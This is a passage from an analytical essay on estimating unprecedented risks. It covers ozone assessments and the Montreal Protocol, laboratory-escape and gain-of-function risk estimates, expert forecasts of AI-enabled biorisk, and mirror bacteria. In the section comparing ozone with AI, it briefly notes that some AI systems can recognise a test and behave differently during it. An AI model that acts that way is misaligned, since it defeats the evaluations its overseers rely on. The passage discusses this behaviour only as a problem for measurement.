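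The estimates also assumed constant emissions. If CFC production had grown by 3% a year, it would have more than quadrupled in 50 years, which would have changed the estimates more than any revision of a reaction rate. A minister who read "2–4%" as a forecast of what would happen without a treaty would have misunderstood it badly. Reason points out that, according to the 1984 report, total ozone could even increase, because other gases such as methane partly offset the effect of CFCs.

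Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) argue in *Learning about ozone depletion* that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, especially when it combines limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. In the early 1980s, for example, estimates of ozone depletion became lower and more precise just as ozone over Antarctica was disappearing.

Even the low estimates of ozone loss implied many additional cases of skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Academy's 1982 finding that each 1% of ozone loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases. If the effect is proportional, a loss of 2–4% would cause 24,000 to 120,000 cases, and a loss of 16.5% would cause about 200,000 to 500,000.

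### Banning spray cans on a theory

*Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, shows that US officials responded differently to the same evidence before the estimates had settled. In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in spray cans, while a federal task force deferred its decision until the Academy had reported. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request for action, citing insufficient evidence of harm.

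The Academy's report of September 1976 supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. The following month, two federal agencies proposed to phase out CFCs in spray cans anyway. The ban on nearly all such uses followed in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was sensible even on the evidence of the time. Spray cans were the country's largest use of CFCs and the easiest to give up, since manufacturers could switch to cheap hydrocarbon gases or pump sprays. If the theory had turned out to be wrong, the government could have lifted the ban with little loss to the country. Without the ban, the added chlorine would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades.

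But the spray-can ban covered only one use of CFCs. Their use in refrigeration, foam and cleaning solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s this growth had made up for much of the reduction in world production. The ban also complicated diplomacy, because each side proposed the rule that would cost it least. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to ban spray cans too, while the European Community preferred a cap on production, which its companies could meet without closing any plants.

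### One assessment in place of several

Governments in those negotiations could cite whichever assessment suited their policy. In 1979 alone, the Academy, NASA and the British government each published one. The Academy estimated 16.5% ozone depletion, while the British government said that such figures meant little.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other agencies therefore organised a joint assessment, which Robert Watson of NASA coordinated. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed, and the three volumes came out in early 1986 as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Its chapter on model predictions describes how the suspected threats had changed since 1974, from the exhaust of high-flying aircraft to CFCs and nitrogen fertilisers. CFCs were still the main concern.

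The assessment estimated that constant emissions would eventually destroy about 9% of global ozone. It also reported that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had roughly doubled in ten years. The second finding was probably more persuasive than any prediction, because it was a measurement and nobody could attribute it to a choice of model.

WMO (1998) lists an earlier international assessment from 1981, but no controls followed it. In March 1985, while scientists were still working on the second assessment, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs.

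### The hole that no model predicted

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. According to RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, October values first fell below 200 Dobson units in 1983. Dobson units measure the amount of ozone overhead, and 300 is typical elsewhere.

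NASA's satellite had recorded the same loss. Its software flagged very low values as possible errors because nobody had ever seen ozone that low. It did not discard the readings, although people often say it did. NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. The rule was reasonable, but because it was based on past experience, it was bound to flag the first signs of something new as possible errors.

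The models had missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere becomes so cold that thin clouds form, and on their particles the two reservoir compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine (Cl₂) escapes as a gas, and when sunlight returns in spring, the light splits it into single atoms that attack ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles, which removes the nitrogen compounds that would normally bind the chlorine again. A reaction between two ClO molecules then allows the destruction to continue at altitudes where free oxygen atoms are too scarce for the 1974 cycle to work.

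Modellers had left out particles because they assumed that the stratosphere contained too few to matter, which is roughly true of most of it in most seasons. Many of the models also treated the whole atmosphere as a single average column of air, so they could not represent a hole over Antarctica. The most important process was missing from the models, as it was from the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets two decades later.

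Molina and Rowland were right about the cause of the ozone loss but wrong about its location. They had expected most of it at an altitude of around 40 km, but the hole was at about 12 to 25 km. In 1976, an assessor would have been right to conclude that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but would have been wrong about how much, where and when in every assessment until 1986.

The hole did not immediately confirm the theory either. RealClimate recounts that two rival explanations were still credible in November 1985: that winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. Each implied different chemistry inside the hole, so researchers could test them by going there.

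### What the negotiators knew

An expedition to Antarctica in 1986 found unusually high levels of active chlorine, but critics could still argue that something else had caused the ozone loss. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from Chile into the ozone hole. On the flight of 16 September, ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. On the same day in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone there could have seen the data.

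The Protocol required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Six months after the Protocol was signed, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA organised with other agencies, reported on the ozone measurements. The table compares the evidence at the two dates.

| Question | At signing, September 1987 | After the Trends Panel, March 1988 |
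|---|---|---|
| Are CFCs accumulating in the atmosphere? | Yes, from measurements | Yes |
| Is there a hole over Antarctica? | Yes, from measurements | Yes |
| Do CFCs cause the hole? | Suspected, with rival theories still open | Yes, as the primary cause |
| Has ozone fallen over populated regions? | Not established | Yes, by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986 over much of the northern hemisphere |
| Would halving CFC use be enough? | Unknown | Evidently not |

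The Trends Panel found a loss where the earlier groups had found none partly because it had seven more years of data. It also corrected errors in the stations' records and looked at each month separately. The losses were largest in winter, so averaging over the year had partly hidden them. Harm can therefore go undetected in an existing record if nobody has analysed the record in the right way.

Nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Three weeks earlier its chairman had told US senators that the evidence did not justify such a step.

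### Reviews that can change the treaty

The negotiators knew they might have chosen the wrong target. The Protocol therefore requires its members to review the controls at least every four years in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Members can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers without asking every country to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

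The Montreal Protocol has separate panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the technology. In the Scientific Assessment Panel's first report, in 1989, the chapter comparing the damage done by different gases drew heavily on a study of CFC substitutes sponsored by fifteen CFC producers. This was an obvious conflict of interest, but more than 50 scientists took part in the study, and the companies needed reliable answers because they were about to build factories for the substitutes and risked another ban if they wrongly declared a product safe.

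WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains that the scientific panel still reports every three or four years and that its co-chairs can raise new issues with governments in between. A four-year cycle is fast enough for gases that last for decades. The timetable for 2026, which the US agency NOAA publishes, includes comments on the first drafts in late 2025, an outside review of the second drafts in April and a meeting in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary. The assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June.

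Atmospheric measurements also give the panel an independent check on what companies and governments report. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. A similar discrepancy exists today for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments asked the panel to further analyze the gap between reported emissions and those that scientists infer from the atmosphere.

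Even with good data, a single year can be misleading about the long-term trend. NOAA (2026) reports that this year's Antarctic hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because unusual weather had strengthened the winds that keep polar air cold. Without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000, the hole would have been around 3.5 million square kilometres larger. Scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

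### Ozone risks that still have no record

The latest quadrennial assessment is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), whose executive summary is out and whose full text is due at the end of December. One of its subjects is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, so assessors have to rely on models and volcanic eruptions. Ozone fell after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, but an injection programme would add particles for decades rather than once.

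The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists other concerns, including more frequent rocket launches and a proposed fleet of supersonic airliners. Supersonic aircraft were the subject of the first assessments in the 1970s, and assessors still depend on models because no large fleet has ever flown. The report also lists wildfire smoke, but scientists could measure its effects directly after the Australian fires of 2019–20.

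Rockets and satellites deserve particular attention because they add particles, which the models of the early 1980s neglected. AIRL Working Group's *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026) reports that satellites are being launched at ten times the rate of a decade ago. Satellites are now designed to burn up completely when they fall, which protects people on the ground but leaves metal particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers have found these metals in stratospheric particles but know little about the chemistry on the particles' surfaces. Assessors should therefore give a low confidence rating to any model result that shows a small effect on ozone, however precise the result is.

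Another risk comes from CFCs and related gases that the treaty lets chemical companies use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Earlier projections assumed that 0.5% would escape, but Reimann et al. (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% of production. They calculate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover 7 years later, with a range of 6 to 11. The delay is a model result, but the earlier projections erred in an assumption about human behaviour, like the assumption of constant emissions in the Academy's estimates.

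### Why the treaty succeeded

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson gives most of the credit to the assessments. In Parson's account, the 1985 assessment was so broad and authoritative that governments stopped arguing about which study to believe and began arguing about controls. After 1987 the technology panels became more important. Engineers from the companies that used CFCs worked out how quickly each use could end, and repeatedly found that it could end sooner than the treaty required.

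The 1981 assessment weakens the first half of this argument, because it was also international and did not lead to controls. By 1986 CFC production was growing again and US companies expected new rules, so the second assessment reached a more receptive audience. The second half is stronger, since the treaty's limits did tighten after the technology panels reported.

DuPont largely abandoned its research on CFC substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The company said it could develop substitutes within about five years if rules made them worth buying. This contradicts the popular explanation that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had replacements ready to sell. The prospect of regulation was a major reason the substitutes were developed, although regulators had good reason to think that chemists could find some.

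The ozone hole is the most popular explanation for the agreement, but the timing is evidence against the simplest version of it. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had established its cause. Still, they had all seen the satellite pictures, and a 40% loss that no model had predicted was a good reason to distrust the models' reassuring estimates, whatever the cause. The hole's effect is much clearer after March 1988, when the Trends Panel attributed it to CFCs and DuPont changed its policy within days.

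The expected benefits also made agreement easier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites US government estimates from the 1980s that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even one-hundredth of those benefits would have exceeded the costs. Nobody can reliably separate these causes with only one treaty to study, but the assessments probably mattered most for the 1987 agreement, while the ozone hole and substitute chemicals probably mattered most for the later phase-out.

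### Where the analogy stops

People have wanted to repeat this success ever since. Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* quotes Al Gore's prediction that many of the treaty's innovations would be "directly applicable" to an agreement on greenhouse gases. Repeating the success on climate proved much harder, although climate change resembles ozone depletion more closely than AI does.

CFCs were easy to measure. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, so a treaty could set limits in tonnes, and monitoring stations could detect cheating from thousands of kilometres away. AI has no comparable unit, because the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, its training and what people connect it to. Tests of AI systems can also be less reliable than measurements of chlorine chemistry, because some systems can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

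Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. AI is a closer match in this respect, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced systems. But once a developer has released a model, anyone with enough computers can copy it, whereas making CFCs takes a chemical plant.

CFCs also had substitutes that did nearly the same job. People wanted cold refrigerators and did not care which gas was inside them. With AI, the capabilities people will pay for are often the ones that create the risk, so a safer product may also be less useful.

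The most important difference is that the ozone hole was a warning that people could survive. The assessors had missed it completely, but it opened over a nearly uninhabited continent and closed again every summer, and governments still agreed on a treaty soon enough to prevent far greater losses. A permanent loss of control over AI might leave no chance to correct such a large mistake.

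## Biosecurity: estimating accidents and attacks that have not occurred

Better measurements corrected the ozone assessors' worst errors, which were about chemistry. The largest unknowns in biosecurity are about people: how often laboratory workers make mistakes without noticing, and whether anyone with the necessary skill wants to start an epidemic. In two cases, assessors estimated much the same risk and reached answers that differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

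Some laboratory accidents are on record. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British laboratory site and infected nearby farms. Assessors disagree about whether a laboratory has ever started a pandemic. Some researchers blame a laboratory or a vaccine trial for the influenza epidemic of 1977. The World Health Organization's advisers concluded in 2025 that most of the available evidence on Covid-19 suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, but they could not rule out a laboratory leak.

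### Two estimates for one laboratory in Kansas

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to build a laboratory for animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. Its staff would study foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely harms people but spreads quickly among livestock. The United States has had no outbreak since 1929. DHS assessed the risk that the virus would escape, and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the assessment.

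In 2010 DHS concluded that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving some other way. The reviewers rejected this because DHS had never estimated the other risk. DHS had also not combined its probabilities across all the escape routes and the laboratory's 50-year life. The reviewers did this in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* and got a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an outbreak during those 50 years, at a cost of $9–50 billion. They thought the true figures could well be higher because DHS had overlooked routine work such as the daily washing of animal pens.

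A 70% risk over 50 years is about 2.4% a year if the risk is constant. Someone who looks at only one year and one escape route at a time could easily find every number reassuring.

In 2012, DHS revised its estimate to 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year, which was about 1,100 times lower than its earlier yearly figure. Part of the drop may have reflected a real reduction in risk, because the architects had finished much more of the design and the reviewers thought it sound. But according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, questionable assumptions had also made the estimate artificially low.

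| Assumption in 2012 | Reviewers' objection | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff always wear respirators near infected animals, and these fail 2.5% of the time | The failure rate is a tenth of the one in a published study of poorly fitting masks | Too low |
| On at least one escape route, staff make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere | DHS gave little justification | Too low |
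| Spilled samples contain a modest amount of virus | Samples in such laboratories usually contain at least 100 times more | Too low |
| All failures are independent | Some failures make others more likely | Probably too low |
| Earthquakes are the likeliest cause of an escape | DHS used a type of shaking that matters little to low buildings | Too high, perhaps by a factor of 20 for the shaking alone |

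The respirator rule is the easiest change to trace. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), workers without respirators had accounted for about half of the 70%, and the reviewers suspected that DHS introduced the rule for that reason. It is reasonable to change a plan after an assessment finds a weakness in it, but the assessor then has to estimate how well people will follow the new rule. The reviewers also doubted that the rule was needed, because later experiments at two other laboratories suggested that a shower and a change of clothes were enough. The 2010 figure for this route may therefore have been too high.

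The respirator rule explains only a little of the difference between the assessments. If half the yearly risk came from that route, removing it would lower the 50-year figure from 70% to about 45%. The rest of the difference came from many smaller choices multiplied together. If three inputs are each ten times too low, their product is 1,000 times too low, which is close to the whole difference.

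DHS also took a mathematical shortcut. For uncertain quantities such as the amount of virus, it calculated results for a low, a middle and a high value and weighted them 5%, 90% and 5%. Quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude are often modeled with a lognormal distribution. If the high value of such a distribution, its 95th percentile, is 100 times the middle value, the shortcut gives an average of about 6 times the middle value, but the true average is about 50 times. The shortcut underestimates the average because it leaves out most of the rare large releases, which contribute most of the risk.

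A reader could have seen from the results that something was wrong, without checking these inputs. DHS estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to cause an escape. This put the risk from everyday operations at about one in a million a year, even though the 2010 assessment and its reviewers had both considered human error the most likely cause. The National Research Council observed that risks this low do not fit experience with most complex industrial systems.

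The reviewers called the 2012 assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" but offered no figure of their own. They also stressed that the assessment's flaws did not mean the building itself was bad. DHS could have helped by recalculating the total with less favourable values for each doubtful input. The government built the laboratory anyway, and it opened in 2023. Three years without an escape would not be enough to show which estimate was closer, even if staff had worked with the virus from the first day.

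### Once in 1,000 years, or once in 33 billion

In 2011 two research teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic naturally, but critics feared that the work itself could cause one. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research, which here meant experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous or better at spreading among mammals.

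Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported the funding pause, then estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from four infections among laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years of American research on dangerous microbes, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of influenza suggested a 5–60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic nobody could stop. Multiplying these gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory.

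To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. They calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

These inputs imply a pandemic death toll of between 17 million and 1.6 billion, but the article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion because of an arithmetic error. The expected toll of 2,000 is consistent with the 17 million figure, so the error does not affect the conclusion, but it shows how easily mistakes get into print even in a calculation with only five numbers.

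Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who led one of the two ferret teams, replied that an average American laboratory was the wrong comparison. His *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* starts with a lower infection rate, because none of the reported infections involved a virus, and then divides it repeatedly to allow for the precautions in Rotterdam and the nature of the virus. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, disputes every step.

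| Fouchier's assumption | Risk divided by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff and work in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | About 3 | The starting rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The starting rate partly includes this too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, if someone notices the infection in time |
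| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the research |

Together, the six assumptions reduce the estimated risk by a factor of nearly 3 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million.

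Fouchier's starting rate is also too low. In his letter, he treats zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as proof that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that, by the rule of three, the upper limit should be about three times that, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier's rate was meant to replace. The true limit is higher still, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories that worked only with bacteria.

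The more serious mistake is to treat the precautions as independent when drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose 5% of infections go unnoticed and neither 100-fold reduction applies to them. Together the two precautions then reduce the risk by a factor of about 20 on average, not 10,000, and 33 billion years becomes 66 million. The 5% is not a pessimistic guess. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three American incidents in which infectious material left secure laboratories at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The precautions at those laboratories could not protect people at the laboratories that received it.

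Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate is better supported but not strong, because it rests on only four infections. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year. They note that their figures may be too high for several reasons, including safer laboratories and the possibility that a virus that spreads among ferrets will not spread among people. The figures may also be too low, for reasons such as less careful laboratories in some other countries. Fouchier is surely right that the Rotterdam laboratory was safer than average, but nobody had the data to say by how much, so an honest range would have been wide.

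The exchange shows why an assumption that lowers the estimated risk should also be applied to the estimated benefits. Fouchier argued that the altered virus probably would not spread well among people, although Lipsitch and Inglesby recall that he had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". But if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are also less useful for their main purpose, which was to identify natural viruses that could cause a pandemic.

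Fouchier also compared the risk with that of natural influenza pandemics, which have occurred about once every 30 years, or roughly 3% a year. Ten laboratories would raise that annual risk by one percentage point, a large increase, if Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure is right, and by almost nothing if Fouchier's is.

### What a comparison can do without an accident rate

All three authors had a position to defend. Fouchier had funding for the research and a related patent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly backed the pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby had also written that people without a personal stake should direct the risk assessment. The government hired an outside firm, Gryphon Scientific, under a $1.1 million contract, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US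 government, set the terms for the assessment in a framework it approved unanimously (NSABB, 2015).

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board that Gryphon's team had assessed relative risk, meaning the change in risk when researchers work with an altered virus instead of a natural one. The team did not try to estimate how often gain-of-function research would cause a pandemic, because it found the data on laboratory workers' mistakes too poor.

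The method works because the least certain number, the yearly probability *a* that a laboratory worker becomes infected, cancels when two viruses are compared. Let *s* be the probability that the infection then spreads out of control, and *d* the number of deaths if it does. The expected number of deaths a year is *a* × *s* × *d*. Suppose a natural virus has an *s* of 1% and a *d* of 10,000, while an altered one has the same *a* but an *s* of 20% and a *d* of 50,000. The altered virus is 20 × 5 = 100 times as risky, whatever the value of *a*.

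A funder with a limited number of inspectors can use the ratio to rank experiments. But the ratio is not enough to decide whether to allow an experiment at all, because it does not resolve the dispute over the infection rate. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2%, the altered virus in this example would cause an average of 20 deaths a year. With Fouchier's rate of one in a million, it would cause an average of one death a century.

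The ratio also depends on the choice of natural virus. The same experiment looks much riskier when compared with an ordinary seasonal strain than with the worst influenza in history. The term *a* cancels only if it is the same for both viruses. It would be lower for the altered virus if staff took more care with it, and higher if the experiments required more handling.

NSABB (2016) used the results in a draft report with seven findings. The first was that gain-of-function studies vary widely in risk and only a small subset needs extra oversight. The evidence could support this conclusion because it required only a ranking of studies by risk. The board also advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The government did so in December 2017, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The new rules applied to work that enhanced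 a pathogen "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people.

Neither phrase has a number attached, so even a clairvoyant who knew every outcome would have to ask what "likely" and "highly" meant before applying them. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a proposal and still reach opposite decisions. The board had good reason not to set a numerical limit on a risk nobody could measure, but it could have put numbers on spread and severity, which Gryphon had modeled.

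In May 2025 a presidential order again halted federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind while officials rewrote the rules. More than ten years after the first funding pause, *a* is still the quantity that lacks a usable estimate, though it is also the easiest to improve. If every high-security laboratory had to report infections, near misses and hours worked, the data would produce a usable estimate within several years, much as the nuclear industry's incident reports do for reactors.

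### Attacks, where the hazard can adapt

The risk of an attack is harder to estimate than the risk of an accident, because attackers are trying to cause harm rather than avoid it, and they can change their plans when defenders add a safeguard. Past attacks are of little help in estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic. A religious group in Oregon made 751 people ill by poisoning salad bars in 1984, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, but neither attack could have become an epidemic.

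*Assessing the bioweapons threat*, published in *Science* in 2015 by Crystal Boddie and colleagues, reports a Delphi survey of about 60 experts. Their estimates of the probability of a large-scale biological attack within ten years covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, with a mean of about 58%.

The mean of 58% contains very little information. If the experts had picked numbers at random, the average would have been about 50%. A minister who heard only "58%" would have thought that the experts considered an attack slightly more likely than not, when many of them thought it very unlikely and many others thought it nearly certain. Boddie and colleagues were right to report the spread of estimates, which is more informative than the mean.

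The ten years are now over, and nobody is publicly known to have carried out such an attack. This is hardly evidence against the mean estimate, which implied a 42% chance of no attack, but it is good evidence against the most confident pessimists. The result favours an expert who put the chance of an attack at 5% over one who put it at 95% by 19 to 1, because the first gave this outcome a 95% probability and the second gave it 5%. The organisers could now score every participant on this question and check whether the experts with access to intelligence did better than the biologists, although one question cannot establish who is well calibrated.

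For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments and companies then also required checks on synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

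These figures are far below Boddie's, but the two surveys do not contradict each other. An attack can be large without killing 100,000 people.

| Situation | Yearly probability | Probability over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| With the AI abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the AI abilities and both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Asking the question three times was a good design because it gives a minister an estimate of what the safeguards would achieve. If the estimates are taken at face value, the safeguards would lower the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points and prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. The comparison between the three probabilities is more trustworthy than any one of them, because an expert who exaggerates the danger by a factor of three probably does so in all three.

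One of the AI abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to tests by SecureBio, which built the test with other researchers. The experts had also underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics.

The experts might not put the risk at 1.5% a year now that AI has passed the test, because they gave that figure when they thought the test was very hard. The early pass may mean that AI is more capable than they expected, or that the test measures less than they supposed. Solving written problems is also different from doing the work by hand. The institute should ask the same experts the question again now that they know the result. Until then, a figure between 0.3% and 1.5% is a fair reading of what they believed, though nobody can check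 whether they were right.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) assessed which steps AI tools could already do instead of estimating a probability. It found that the tools could design fairly simple biological molecules but not a completely new virus, partly because the data to train such a tool did not exist. Making any design in a laboratory also remained a serious obstacle. The report advised the government to watch for the kinds of data that would let AI tools design such a virus. Scenario builders use similar early indicators.

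A statement about what AI cannot yet do should include a date by which it will be reviewed. In September 2025, six months after the report, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. The result did not refute any of the committee's conclusions, because these viruses cannot infect people and the researchers had started from a known virus. But it meant that one of the reassuring conclusions needed review sooner than most readers would have expected.

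A full account of how a biological attack might succeed could help someone carry it out, a problem ozone assessors never had. Biosecurity assessors therefore can't safely follow the usual advice to publish every step of a risk model and every expert's reasons. They can publish the questions, the numbers and the pooling rule, and let reviewers with security clearance read the rest. Outsiders then have to trust those reviewers, so it is important that someone independent chooses them.

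### Mirror bacteria

Some biological risks come from organisms that nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous, and published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside it.

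They argue that scientists might be able to build a mirror bacterium within a few decades. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to respond to it, because they recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, and it might still find enough food to grow. If all of this is true, it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species, and nobody would have a way to remove it.

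The scientists gave no overall probability. Any number would have been a guess, because every step rests on theory or on experiments with isolated molecules. They also could not have simply multiplied the probabilities of the steps, because most steps depend on the same claim, that ordinary life interacts poorly with mirror molecules. If that claim is true for immune systems, it is more likely to be true for the natural enemies of mirror organisms too. It could also make food harder for mirror organisms to find, which would lower the risk.

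The case for acting does not need a precise probability, because the precaution would sacrifice so little. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, no industry depends on one, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules for medicines without living mirror cells. In the earlier example of ministers deciding whether to act early, cutting the cost of the precaution from 5 units to 0.1 lowers the probability needed to justify acting from 7.7% to about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. Given the scientists' argument, it is hard to put the danger below that threshold.

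Several of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave up the goal. Researchers usually have an interest in finding their own field safe, so a warning that goes against that interest deserves more weight than one from people with nothing to lose, though the biology behind it could still be wrong.

At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, discussion moved from whether to build a mirror bacterium, which almost nobody defended, to where research should stop. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The chemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism remains a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions would hold back valuable research. This objection is important because each earlier stage of research that a ban covers would hold back more valuable work and prevent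 less harm. A ban on whole mirror cells is easy to justify on present evidence, but banning some of the components would require a better estimate of how much closer they bring anyone to making a cell.

Researchers can also test some of the steps without building anything alive, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules. A strong immune response would weaken the warning considerably.

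### What Asilomar proves

People who think such warnings are overdone often cite a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California. Biologists had just learned to move genes between species, and some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. After a voluntary pause on some experiments, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met and agreed that the research should resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, and the feared epidemics did not occur.

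Gene-splicing may have caused no harm because the danger was always small or because the precautions worked. Most of the world's gene-splicing has taken place since the rules were loosened, in thousands of laboratories, and the harm still has not appeared. Strict containment therefore cannot explain its absence, and the average experiment was evidently very safe. If researchers have completed a million laboratory-years of this work without starting an epidemic, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of about 3 in a million per laboratory-year.

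The biologists were not necessarily wrong to be cautious, because in 1975 they had none of those laboratory-years to look at. The precautions caused some delay and required some expensive equipment, but the biologists could undo the rules once they knew more, and they did. Tests also helped them judge the risk. In the late 1970s, government researchers put a mouse tumour virus's genes into bacteria inside a high-security laboratory and found the modified bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself.

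Asilomar also does not show that scientists' fears about new biology are usually exaggerated, because it is only one case. People cite it because the harm did not happen, just as they cite tobacco because the harm did. To estimate a base rate, an assessor would have to list all such scientists' warnings, including the one about CFCs and those now forgotten, before counting how many came true.

The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. While the biologists were discussing accidents, the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that later used the same techniques. The reassuring record since 1975 covers accidents in ordinary research and provides very little evidence about deliberate misuse.

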